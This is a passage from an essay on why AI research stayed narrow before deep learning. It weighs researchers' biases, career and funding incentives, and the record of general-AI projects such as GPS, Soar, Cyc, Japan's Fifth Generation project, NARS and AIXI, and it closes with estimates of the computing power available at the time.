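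He reacted differently to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016. He thought it applied fairly general techniques to one game, so he concluded that existing methods would go further towards generality than he had expected. This suggests a way to detect the bias. A researcher who judges fairly will consider how a program works and how much of its method could be used elsewhere, while one who dismisses every success in the same words, whatever the method, is changing the standard after it has been met. Nobody seems to have compared researchers in this way, and in the 1990s there were few successes like AlphaGo for them to dismiss.

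### The advocates' own biases

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when similar projects have overrun. In a 1990s study, the psychologist Roger Buehler and two colleagues asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took about 55.

Pennachin and Goertzel seem to have noticed this danger but not avoided it. They wrote that integrated designs such as their own, Novamente, had "an excellent chance of making it to the AGI finish line". In the next sentence they admitted that, judging by the history of AI, researchers' intuitions about their own projects are "highly chancy". They added that, because the designs in their book contradicted one another, a good many of the contributors must be seriously wrong. This reasoning from base rates is sound, but they did not lower their estimate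 for Novamente.

Goertzel made a similar misjudgement about his rivals. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) quotes an interviewer's report that he expected the field to move from narrow AI towards AGI within a few years, because deep neural networks were "going to run out of steam fairly soon". The field did turn towards AGI, but mainly through deep neural networks. His forecast would have suited him and his colleagues, since he had spent his career on other designs. In 2020 he described the AGI conferences as the main gathering of people who wanted AGI and weren't obsessed with deep neural networks.

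Some advocates also had strong personal reasons to hope. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack at fifty-seven. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil says this first interested him in near-future technology, and that he is certain his father will be back soon.

A group's average opinion can be far from the truth even if everyone in it reasons without bias. Suppose that AGI is really 40 years away, and that researchers' guesses are spread evenly from 10 years to 70. If everyone who guesses less than 20 years goes into AGI research, the average guess among AGI researchers will be 15 years, which is 25 too low. The average among everyone else will be 45, which is only 5 too high. Self-selection distorts the average in both groups, but much more in the smaller one, and AGI researchers were a very small group.

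Advocates of AGI now also have a financial reason to believe in it. Hanna and Bender trace the varying definitions of AGI partly to the finances of the people trying to build it, and mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI" around the office. But money doesn't explain well why advocates believed in AGI in the early 2000s, when there was hardly any money in it and they could have had easier careers in data mining.

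Heaven (2025) made a harsher criticism in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review in October. He argues that belief in AGI involves magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a longing for transcendence. He also argues that the belief serves the interests of powerful technology companies and draws enormous amounts of money and talent away from more tangible problems.

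The comparison to a conspiracy theory is fair for believers who treat every missed date as a postponement. Brooks had similarly complained that no evidence could refute claims about an AGI that nobody knew how to build. But conspiracy theories are normally about a group secretly causing events, whereas AGI advocates publish their designs and hold press conferences. Many of their claims can also be shown to be false. Legg, for example, attached a date and a probability to his forecast, which a conspiracy theorist would be unlikely to do. Companies' profiting from belief in AGI doesn't make the belief false, since oil companies also profit from the true belief that there is oil under the North Sea.

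### How to tell a bias from a judgement

The cause of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, so critics who want to explain an error by a bias first have to show that there was an error. Grief over his father's death may have led Kurzweil to study the future, but anyone can check his figures for the price of computing without knowing about it. Similarly, a researcher who avoided general AI in 1995 for fear of ridicule could still have been right that nobody knew how to build it.

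That step is easy to skip. Roy-Stang and Davies note that psychologists have named more than 200 behavioural biases, that some have several names, and that there is no agreed way of classifying them. With so many to choose from, anyone can find one that fits an opponent, attributing pessimism about AGI to the vividness of past failures or optimism to the planning fallacy.

If people are biased rather than honestly mistaken, their errors should mostly run in one direction and continue after they have had a chance to learn from them. Their opinions should also depend more on their position, such as their job or group, than on the evidence.

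AI researchers have erred in both directions. Simon's 1965 forecast was much too early, as were those of many of his colleagues. If there was a bias against general AI, it must have appeared later, perhaps as the overcorrection that Goertzel described. Dated forecasts can test this idea. If it is right, researchers' errors should have switched from too early to too late after the first winter.

As for learning from feedback, Legg says that Hinton and Bengio eventually changed their minds about his forecast. They took a long time, but for most of that time there was little evidence that should have persuaded them. A biased person would have been more likely to explain the new systems away.

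The influence of researchers' position is harder to separate from that of evidence. In Goertzel's account, people took AGI seriously once there was money in it. Companies put in that money partly because AI systems had started to work, so the change in opinion could reflect new evidence as well as people's position. The most informative witnesses are people whose conclusions went against their own hopes, as Brooks's did. What he had seen in two decades of work on artificial creatures explains his doubts about AGI much better than availability bias or fear of ridicule does.

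## The case that incentives, not beliefs, kept research narrow

Researchers may also have kept to narrow problems because narrow work won them grants, publications and jobs, whatever they believed about general AI. These incentives could explain the preference without any bias or considered judgement. Someone who thought general AI possible and important would still have needed a sponsor for it and a university willing to keep employing them. Several of the field's most senior figures, who wanted general AI themselves, attributed its neglect at least partly to these incentives.

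### What senior insiders said

In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson wrote that the field's emphasis had shifted from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly skilled in one limited area. He expected the field to turn back soon and build general programs that would use the specialised ones as tools. In slides for a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he listed fields that were using AI's methods, including genomics, geology and business. He added that researchers were doing little work towards human-level AI, and asked why.

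One of his answers was embarrassment. In a passage Santilli reproduces, Bostrom quotes Nilsson as writing that concern for respectability had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". Nilsson had heard colleagues argue that, now that the field had made solid progress, it should not risk its reputation. Bostrom adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory for many years, largely agreed with Nilsson.

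Nilsson's *Routes to the Summit* gives a more flattering explanation, comparing AI researchers to mountaineers. To get higher, they improved their equipment, which included Bayesian networks and programs that learn from rewards. The equipment proved so useful that many left the mountain for "green valleys", where they applied it to problems in biology, business and defence. The appeal of this other work was enough to draw them away from general AI without anyone forbidding it.

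In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy wrote that slow progress and "the demand to exploit what has been discovered" had led many people to redefine AI. Some of the new definitions left humans to do parts of the job that a human-level program should do itself. He thought that taking these definitions seriously held back progress, especially by students.

John McCarthy saw computer chess as an example of a prize that rewarded the wrong thing. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, while IBM estimated that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could examine three. According to Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy thought that needing so much computation showed how poorly people understood the principles of AI. He wanted tournaments to severely limit computing power so that entrants would concentrate on scientific advances.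 IBM's engineers had won without such limits, and the company dismantled the machine after the match.

Marvin Minsky told an audience at Boston University that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", Wired reported in 2003. He complained that the makers of expert systems had to start again with every new problem because their programs never built up any common sense. He also complained that graduate students were wasting years soldering little robots instead of making them smart.

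In his presidential address to AAAI, *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Brachman (2006) warned that a field once united by a vision of intelligent machines had become a loose set of specialities with little interest in one another. He thought that if intelligence comes from many parts working together, none of them intelligent alone, a field made up entirely of specialists has no place for anyone to study how the parts combine.

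These men agreed that AI had narrowed but disagreed about why. In *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, Sloman (2006) attributed some of the fragmentation to researchers repeatedly misdiagnosing why their extravagant predictions had failed. They concluded that they had used the wrong tools or the wrong way of representing knowledge, so one fashion followed another and left behind factions that knew little of each other's work. That explanation concerns what researchers believed, so better incentives might not have helped.

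The insiders also had interests. McCarthy had spent decades on systems based on logic, which he called the most awkward approach "except for all the others that have been tried", and he complained as statistical methods were taking over. Brachman acknowledged that a fragmented field would have less use for an organisation like the one he led. Another AAAI president, Mackworth (2006), wrote a cheerful message in the same issue of AI Magazine, titled *AI@50 We Are Golden!* He took the field's struggles and debates as a sign of health, and thought that researchers who no longer worried about their status could now collaborate with other disciplines.

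### Grants, papers and posts

Nilsson's best evidence comes from his own attempts to get funding. He had directed work on Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own actions, and in the 1970s and 1980s he proposed further research on robots that could do many kinds of work. Potential sponsors sometimes asked exactly what the robot would do. Nilsson recalled that the answer "general purpose" seldom satisfied people with specific problems to solve, and that robotics researchers sometimes had to work on special tasks such as industrial automation. He still believed in general-purpose robots after sponsors had turned them down, so in his case, at least, the incentive to do narrow work conflicted with his beliefs.

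Sponsors probably grew more cautious each time a commercial AI boom collapsed. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, points out that these busts changed research funding and research trends as well as investment. The National Research Council reports that controversy over AI affected the field's funding and the aims of many research programmes. A researcher could therefore lose support for a project on general AI because a company selling expert systems had failed.

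Publishing was another difficulty. Brooks once listed four abilities he would like machines to have: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A researcher who made a little progress on all four in one machine would have had trouble publishing the work. Vision specialists would have compared the machine's object recognition with the best vision program, language specialists would have done the same with its grammar, and the machine would probably have lost every comparison. In a 1996 report on the state of the field, Doyle and other researchers divided AI into ten areas, and treated building integrated architectures that reproduce features of human thought as part of one of them, cognitive modelling.

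Minsky argued in 1961 that a learning machine would have to work through a graded sequence of problems, using what it had learned from earlier ones to solve later ones. Nilsson thought this was exactly right. But American universities usually decide after about six years whether to give a young professor tenure, a permanent post. A professor who followed Minsky's advice might by then have had only a machine with a toddler's abilities to show, while a colleague in speech recognition could point to six years of falling error rates.

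Long projects could survive if they produced results on the way. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, began work on draughts in 1989 and took eighteen years to prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. His team's program had become the man–machine world champion after five years, when the human champion withdrew because of illness. Schaeffer was as patient as any AGI researcher, but his problem had a definite end and his program could play matches before he reached it.

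Incentives don't explain every departure from general AI. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written for his doctorate, could discuss a simulated world of toy blocks in English and move the blocks on request. It caused great excitement, and Winograd would have had little trouble getting support for a successor, but he soon abandoned this line of work. Nilsson suggests that Winograd had learned how much knowledge even the toy blocks required, and despaired of giving computers enough to match people's use of language. Winograd wrote in 2004 that the relevant science might take decades or more, and that AI had meanwhile taken on "much more doable goals".

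Tenure offers a possible test. If young researchers avoided general AI mainly to get permanent posts, many should have moved towards it once they had tenure. Nilsson saw few signs by 2008 that researchers were returning to general AI. But tenured professors still need grants, and their students need jobs, so their staying in narrow AI would not rule out incentives altogether.

### When sensible choices add up badly

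The philosopher Philip Kitcher explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) how scientists can each choose sensibly and still spread themselves badly across a field. He imagined chemists with two methods of finding the structure of an important molecule. Even if they all agree which method is more promising, it is usually better for some of them to try the other, because the more promising one may fail, and the hundredth person to work on a method adds much less to its chances of success than the tenth.

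An invented example shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose 100 researchers divide themselves between narrow and general AI, and success in either is worth the same. If n people work on narrow AI, their chance of success is 0.9n/(n + 10), so ten people would have a 45 per cent chance and ninety would have 81 per cent. General AI is harder. If m people work on it, their chance is 0.2m/(m + 10), which stays below 20 per cent however many people join.

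The total expected gain is the sum of the two chances. It is highest at about m = 28, where moving one more person in either direction would lower one chance by about as much as it raised the other.

But researchers who want credit try to maximise their own expected share rather than the field's total. With 72 people on narrow AI and 28 on general AI, each narrow researcher can expect 1.1 per cent of a prize and each general researcher about half as much. General researchers therefore move to narrow AI until the shares are equal, which leaves about 12 in general AI. If one person then moved back, general AI's chance of success would rise by about 0.4 percentage points and narrow AI's would fall by less than 0.1. The field would gain, but the person who moved would expect slightly less credit.

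If colleagues give only half the usual credit for general work, because of the kind of stigma that Legg and Goertzel remember, the number falls to 2.

| Who decides | People on general AI | Chance of narrow success | Chance of general success | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who wants the highest total | 28 | 79% | 15% | 0.94 |
| Each researcher, with equal credit | 12 | 81% | 11% | 0.92 |
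| Each researcher, with credit for general work halved | 2 | 82% | 3% | 0.85 |

Nobody in this example is biased or mistaken about the odds, yet self-interest and a little stigma cut the chance of general AI from 15 per cent to 3 per cent. Kitcher did not conclude that ambition is bad for science. If all 100 researchers joined the project that was more likely to succeed, nobody would work on general AI. The desire for credit leads 12 of them to work on it, because each member of a small group gets a larger share of the credit.

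The result depends heavily on how tractable general AI is. If its highest possible chance of success is 1 per cent instead of 20, the best number of people to work on it falls to about 1. Self-interested researchers would then all avoid it, and the field would lose almost nothing.

An advocate could reply that general AI is worth far more than any narrow success. If it were worth twenty times as much, that would exactly offset the lower chance of success, and the best number would again be about 28. So anyone who blames incentives for the neglect of general AI also has to argue that it was tractable or valuable enough to deserve more people. Researchers who saw no theory to build from would have doubted that more people could do much, and nobody could measure the real curves in 1995.

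### Do scientists avoid risk?

Kitcher's argument is theoretical, but later researchers have measured how scientists respond to risk. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2015) analysed the abstracts of more than six million biomedicine and chemistry papers published between 1934 and 2008. It treated the literature as a network, linking two chemicals whenever an abstract mentioned both. A paper could introduce a new chemical, connect two known ones for the first time, or revisit an existing connection. More than 60 per cent of the papers made no new connection.

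The innovative papers were more likely to attract many citations, but Foster and his colleagues concluded that this extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of ending with nothing to publish. Suppose a safe project has a 90 per cent chance of producing a paper with 10 citations, and a bold one has a 50 per cent chance of producing a paper with 15. On average, the safe project would earn 9 citations and the bold one 7.5. Foster and his colleagues could see only published papers, so they had to infer how often bold projects fail.

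Funding terms can change how much failure harms a researcher. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied 73 biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity. The institute funds people for five years at a time, reviews them leniently the first time and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, typically gave shorter grants for particular projects. The economists compared the 73 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but did not have the institute's support, giving more weight to those with the most similar earlier records.

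They estimated that the institute's support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The supported scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. This is what one would expect if longer and more forgiving funding encourages people to take risks. But the institute also chose its scientists for their promise and gave them generous budgets, which may explain some of the difference.

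These findings make it more plausible that AI researchers avoided general AI for career reasons, but they come from a very different kind of research. A biologist who connects two chemicals for the first time can test the connection with established methods, and the risky work may succeed within a few years, whereas AGI researchers had no established method. AI researchers may also have found it easier to get publishable results from a failing project. For example, the team behind Soar could publish a paper on rule matching whether or not Soar ever became generally intelligent.

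In the 1960s, AI researchers also had funding that tolerated failure, and they used some of the freedom that DARPA gave them to build the general schemes that later disappointed Lighthill. More such funding in the 1990s would probably have led to more attempts at general AI, but studies of biologists can't show whether any of those attempts would have succeeded.

Universities' preference for novelty may also have discouraged plain engineering, as well as bold theory. *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*, an opinion piece about the 2020s, argues that academics need an original line of research to win grants, while much recent progress has come from engineers making existing systems larger.

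### Were funders right to ask for results?

The sponsors had a fair question when they asked what Nilsson's robot would do. They had limited money, often from taxpayers, and had heard large promises before. If they had accepted "general purpose" as an answer, they would have had no way to tell a good proposal from a hopeless one.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) says that there were nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers. Without an agreed way to evaluate AGI, a sponsor with enough money to fund one project could hardly have chosen well among them.

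Nilsson tried to make the goal easier to check. In a 2005 article quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. The jobs he sampled from an American list included dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected even colleagues who wanted human-level AI to call the test far too difficult. He planned to ask them what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs. Adams and colleagues adopted his statement as a practical goal for AGI research.

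The test defines success clearly, but it would have been a poor basis for awarding grants. The full list had more than 1,500 jobs. A company that wrote a separate, narrow program for each of 300 jobs would score up to 20 per cent, while a machine that learned like a small child might score nothing for years. Nilsson argued for systems that people could teach to do any of the jobs, but a sponsor who paid for the score alone would still have got narrow AI.

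His earlier challenge, from 1996, would have been more useful to sponsors. He proposed building a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. It would have to do, or learn to do, any task people could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, including tasks its programmers had not anticipated. A sponsor could check whether the robot had lasted the year, and a collection of programs for known tasks would fail. By 2009 a Stanford project led by Andrew Ng was working towards this goal, and its robot had picked up unfamiliar objects in 87.8 per cent of test attempts.

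So researchers could keep a general aim and still tell a sponsor what to look for. Sponsors could also ask for integration. In the 2000s DARPA funded work on a computerised personal assistant that would reason, learn from experience and explain what it was doing. The agency called this its first broad programme on such systems since the 1980s. SRI managed one of the projects, CALO, in which more than thirty participants from American universities and companies combined their expertise in learning, language, planning and other subfields. Their willingness to join suggests that much of the division Brachman complained about resulted from what funders had been paying for.

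Incentives could eventually favour general AI too. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers who rejected human-level AI as a goal, remarked that "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson answered that human cognition is expensive, and that the prospect of replacing paid workers would create a "strong and irresistible urge" to automate whatever they do. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's goal but warns that AI that imitates people could concentrate power and leave those without it no way to improve their position.

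If Nilsson was right about the urge, self-interest could also draw too many people into general AI. In the example of the 100 researchers, suppose the reward for making general AI becomes ten times larger while its value to the field stays the same. The best number of people to work on it is still about 28, but about 73 would choose to.

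## What the attempts at general AI achieved before deep learning

Whether more researchers should have worked on general AI depends partly on how tractable it was, and the best evidence of that is what people had achieved since first attempting it in the 1950s. Wang writes that the early ambitious projects all failed to reach their goal. They failed for different reasons, though, and some produced tools that narrow AI researchers used for years afterwards.

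### Newell's two attempts

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, but all its methods were specific to logic. In GPS they separated the problem-solving method from the description of the problem, so one program could work on many tasks.

*In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) illustrates the method of the General Problem Solver (GPS) with a journey. Someone in Pittsburgh wants to get to an office in Menlo Park, California. GPS compares the person's position with the goal and finds a difference of more than 2,000 miles. It looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind and picks a flight. But the person isn't at the airport and has no ticket, so GPS treats each obstacle as a new problem and applies the same method.

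By the end of the 1960s GPS had solved eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. A programmer still had to tell it which actions were possible and which facts mattered. In the journey example, the programmer has already decided that tickets matter and the colour of the aeroplane doesn't. Making that decision is often the hard part of solving a problem. Pennachin and Goertzel add that GPS did not learn, so solving ten kinds of problem did not make it any better at the eleventh.

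Newell spent much of his later career on these limitations. In the mid-1970s he led a project to build a large system of if–then rules that people would teach by instruction instead of programming. No version could take general instructions, and Newell called the project "a first-class failure". But it produced OPS5, which became one of the most widely used languages for writing such rules. John McDermott, who had worked on the project, used an earlier version of the language to write R1, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. R1 was one of the first AI systems that a company used every day.

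Newell's architecture Soar, from the early 1980s, could learn. When its rules didn't settle what to do next, it treated the gap as a new problem, tried out the options internally, and stored the answer as a new rule so that it wouldn't get stuck in the same place again. Its most impressive result came in 1997, when a version with over 5,000 rules flew more than 700 simulated sorties in a 48-hour American military exercise. But programmers had written those rules with help from expert pilots, much as they would have worked with specialists to build an expert system. Soar's learning could also slow it down, because some of the rules it added took a long time to match against the situation.

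Pennachin and Goertzel thought Soar had once seemed to be aimed at human-level AI but had since been reduced to testing theories about limited kinds of thinking. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) describes "vast progress" towards a general theory of the mind. Newell wanted to explain human thought as well as build a machine, and he got much further with the explanation.

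### Cyc

Before Cyc, Douglas Lenat had written two programs that made discoveries, one of them in elementary mathematics. Each did well at first and then stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that a program learns only at the edge of what it already knows, so a program that knows almost nothing can't learn much. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes his plan to enter about a million pieces of common sense by hand, after which the program would know enough to learn the rest, largely by reading.

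The entries were facts too obvious to put in an encyclopedia. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Many of these facts have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. However, a heart surgeon can see the heart, and nobody can see either in total darkness. Lenat's staff therefore also had to record the circumstances in which each fact holds.

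Lenat's team had entered about a million facts into Cyc by 1995, after 100 person-years of work. Prototypes could spot mistakes in a company's records, such as a hiring date earlier than the employee's date of birth. Lenat wrote that he had started "knowing we had little chance of success", but now had very high hopes for the next ten years.

Cyc never reached the stage of learning mostly by itself. *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, reports that it grew to 30 million rules over 40 years and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, the first million entries took about 12 minutes of work each. If Liu's count is comparable with Lenat's, the next 29 million took about 8 minutes each. If Cyc had been learning from books, this should have fallen to seconds. Entries did take several times less work after about 2015, but by then many of them probably recorded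 business rules that customers had already written down.

*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Its known uses, such as helping a hospital find patients for clinical studies, were jobs that ordinary databases and expert systems also did. Outsiders could not easily judge whether Cyc did them better, because its developer published little and did not enter it in public benchmarks. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in describing the world with logic, though he had never managed to use it himself.

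### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project in 1982. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the aim as a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. The engineers' own target was more modest. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) describes it as a prototype with 1,000 processors that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. An inference is a single step of reasoning, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is human and all humans are mortal.

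*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) put the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. The engineers did most of what they had set out to do. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, reports in its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* that its parallel machines had about 1,000 processors in total and ran some programs hundreds of times faster than a single processor could. The figures in Kahaner's report imply about 200,000 inferences a second for each processor, so 1,000 processors would manage about 200 million a second if they lost little time to coordination. That speed is within the project's target range.

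The project roughly reached its target speed but did not come close to producing a machine that thinks. The engineers had assumed that logical inference was the core of intelligent computing, but fast inference is of little use without the right knowledge to reason from, which was Lenat's view. The legal reasoning system and genetic data tools they built were further examples of expert systems.

The project also had a commercial problem. According to a 1992 New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the computer industry had moved in another direction, and the government was offering the software free to anyone. The larger programs ran only on the project's special machines, so the institute planned to spend two more years moving them to ordinary ones.

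Some computer scientists judged the project more kindly. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven, 1992) called it a major success. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) said that most foreign researchers admired its vision and thought its main failure was the lack of commercially competitive hardware. Tick had worked at the institute and had reason to be generous, but the project probably deserved praise for its parallel programming. That work contributed to computer science but gave researchers who wanted general AI little to build on.

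### Cog, NARS and Novamente

The other attempts were much smaller. Brooks began Cog at MIT in 1993, after building insect-like robots. He thought a machine could develop humanlike intelligence only if it had a humanlike body and people to interact with. Cog had a head, a torso and two arms. Over about ten years it learned to reach for things it saw, and it could turn a crank and play with a Slinky. Its makers programmed most of these skills separately, and the skills never combined into anything like the mind of a young child. The project had ended by the mid-2000s.

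NARS was mostly the work of Wang and a few students and collaborators. Its logic attaches two numbers to every belief. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and the confidence is n/(n + 1), where n is the amount of evidence. If nine of the ten swans NARS has observed were white, its belief that swans are white has frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.91. After 1,000 swans, 900 of them white, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 0.999. NARS can therefore distinguish a well-supported belief from one based on little evidence, and revise either when new evidence arrives. Pennachin and Goertzel noted that others had tried uncertain logics, but that nobody had tried one with such explicit ambitions for general AI. Up to 2012, however, NARS's published demonstrations were mostly small reasoning exercises, which didn't show whether the logic would still work with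 as much knowledge as a child has.

Goertzel and his colleagues designed Novamente to combine several methods, including probabilistic logic and programs that evolve by trial and error, around a single store of knowledge. They soon found that most of the ideas behind existing techniques had to be "reinvented" to work together. Novamente controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks such as fetching by imitating people, but it never produced Goertzel's talking parrots. Goertzel's company supported itself with narrow work, such as analysing genetic data. In 2008 Goertzel and others released part of the design as OpenCog, which anyone could use and extend. By 2012 neither system had been shown to do much that its methods could not do separately.

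### AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter defined mathematically in 2000, considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It weights these programs as the Legg–Hutter measure weights environments, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then calculates the reward each possible action would bring if each program were the true one, and takes the action with the highest weighted total.

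Suppose only two programs still fit. Under the first, 10 bits long, going left earns 1 point and going right earns nothing. Under the second, 12 bits long, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI goes left. If going right earned 5 points under the longer program, AIXI would go right.

Nobody can run AIXI, because some programs run for ever without producing an answer and no general method can identify all of them. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, but it is far too slow to use. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is roughly the space needed to store a twelve-letter word. Using one operation per program, a machine that performs 7 × 10¹² operations a second would take 5.7 billion years to choose its first move.

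In 2011 Hutter, Joel Veness and three colleagues published a much cruder approximation of AIXI that did run. The same program learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a cut-down version of Pac-Man without being told the rules, so it really was general, though on a tiny scale. With AIXI, researchers had the precise theory that most other attempts lacked, but they couldn't learn from it how to build a system that could cope with anything as complicated as a kitchen.

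### What narrow research delivered

Chess programs first became stronger, and then programmers learned to get strong play from less computing. In 1988 Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Deep Blue lost its first match with Kasparov in 1996 and won the second in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. It examined about 8 million positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. By 2009 a program on a mobile phone could win a strong tournament while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

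Progress in speech recognition was slower but easy to measure. In about 1990 Sphinx, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, recognised up to 96 per cent of the words in a test with a vocabulary of 997, when it was given some information about which words were likely to follow which. Dictation software for ordinary continuous speech went on sale in 1997. In telephone conversations, which were much harder, the best systems got more than 40 per cent of the words wrong in the mid-1990s and about 15 per cent wrong by 2004.

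In computer vision, the best neural networks misread less than 1 per cent of handwritten digits on a standard test in 1998, compared with about 12 per cent for a simple statistical method. Banks were already using such networks to read cheques. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for 98 per cent of a drive of about 2,850 miles across the United States, while people worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a method that found faces in video at 15 frames a second on an ordinary processor, and camera makers later adopted similar methods.

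Narrow research had its failures too. In 2011 the winning program in a large contest to name the main object in a photograph was wrong about a quarter of the time, even when allowed five guesses per photograph. The comparison is also partly unfair, because thousands of people worked on speech and vision and only a few dozen groups on general AI. But Deep Blue's core team had only about half a dozen members. Small groups could succeed if they knew what they were trying to improve, which was much harder to define in general AI.

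### Was there enough computing power?

The roboticist Hans Moravec had a simpler explanation for AI's slow progress. He thought its computers were far too weak. In the late 1990s he estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that begins to process what we see. The retina handles about a million points roughly ten times a second, and a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each point, so matching the retina would take about 10⁹ instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

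He estimated that a typical AI program in 1998 ran on about 5 × 10⁸ instructions a second, or 1/200,000 of a brain's computing power. From the 1960s until about 1990, the figure had been closer to 10⁶ instructions a second. His estimate of the brain's computing power is rough because it assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and others have proposed figures a thousand times higher. Even if his estimate was a thousand times too high, AI researchers' machines were still too weak to match a brain.

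Later systems allow a more direct check. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable connections and trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per connection for each word or piece, or about 3.15 × 10²³ in total. The world's fastest computer in mid-2001, ASCI White, performed about 7.2 × 10¹² operations a second and would have needed nearly 1,400 years to train GPT-3.

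By contrast, it took only about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train AlexNet, the network that won the photograph contest in 2012 and began the deep-learning boom.

| Machine | Operations a second | Time to train AlexNet | Time to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer of about 2001 | 10⁹ | 16 years | 10 million years |
| ASCI White, 2001 | 7.2 × 10¹² | 19 hours | 1,400 years |
| Moravec's estimate of a brain | 10¹⁴ | 1.4 hours | 100 years |

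These times are approximate, because real programs seldom reach a machine's rated speed and operations on different machines aren't exactly equivalent. Still, researchers could not have produced GPT-3 in 2001, however enthusiastic they were. ASCI White cost about $110 million, and finishing the job in one year would have taken nearly 1,400 of them, at about $150 billion. Waiting was far cheaper, because by late 2011 the fastest computer, Japan's K, could have done the whole calculation in about a year. If ASCI White had started in 2001, it would have been less than 1 per cent of the way through by then.

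Advocates of general AI can object that GPT-3's method was very inefficient and that more efficient ones must exist, since a child learns to talk after hearing perhaps tens of millions of words, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 processed. Wang had always said that intelligence meant coping with too little computing power. The calculation rules out only one route to general AI, and people who worked on NARS or Soar were trying others. But none of them had found an efficient method by 2012, and the figures for AlexNet suggest that computing speed was not the only obstacle. ASCI White could have trained that network in a day, but nobody yet had the million labelled photographs to train it on, and few people expected such a large network to work so well.

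### Would more money have helped?

Advocates reply that almost nobody funded general AI. NARS had a professor and a few students, Novamente had to earn its own money, and AIXI was mostly the work of a few people doing mathematics. It would be harsh to fault these projects for achieving less than fields with far more researchers and decades of government support.

Lack of money doesn't explain the other failures, because the best-funded projects did not come noticeably closer to general AI than the worst-funded ones. Cyc had $200 million, the Fifth Generation project had about $400 million, and Soar had decades of support, much of it from the military.

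Cyc and the Fifth Generation project both relied on hand-written logic, and they show fairly clearly that money could not make that approach succeed. They are much weaker evidence of what the same money would have achieved with machines that learned from data. The Fifth Generation project is weak evidence on either point, because most of its money went into fast parallel computers, despite the publicity about thinking machines.

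Treleaven defended the choice of logic by saying there had been no alternative, because useful neural networks were still "a good seven years away" in 1982. If that is right, a larger budget in 1982 would have funded more work on logic. Both projects committed early to the best tools of the day and kept using them for years while others developed better ones. The New York Times reporter likewise argued that Japan's famous patience had become a liability in this case.

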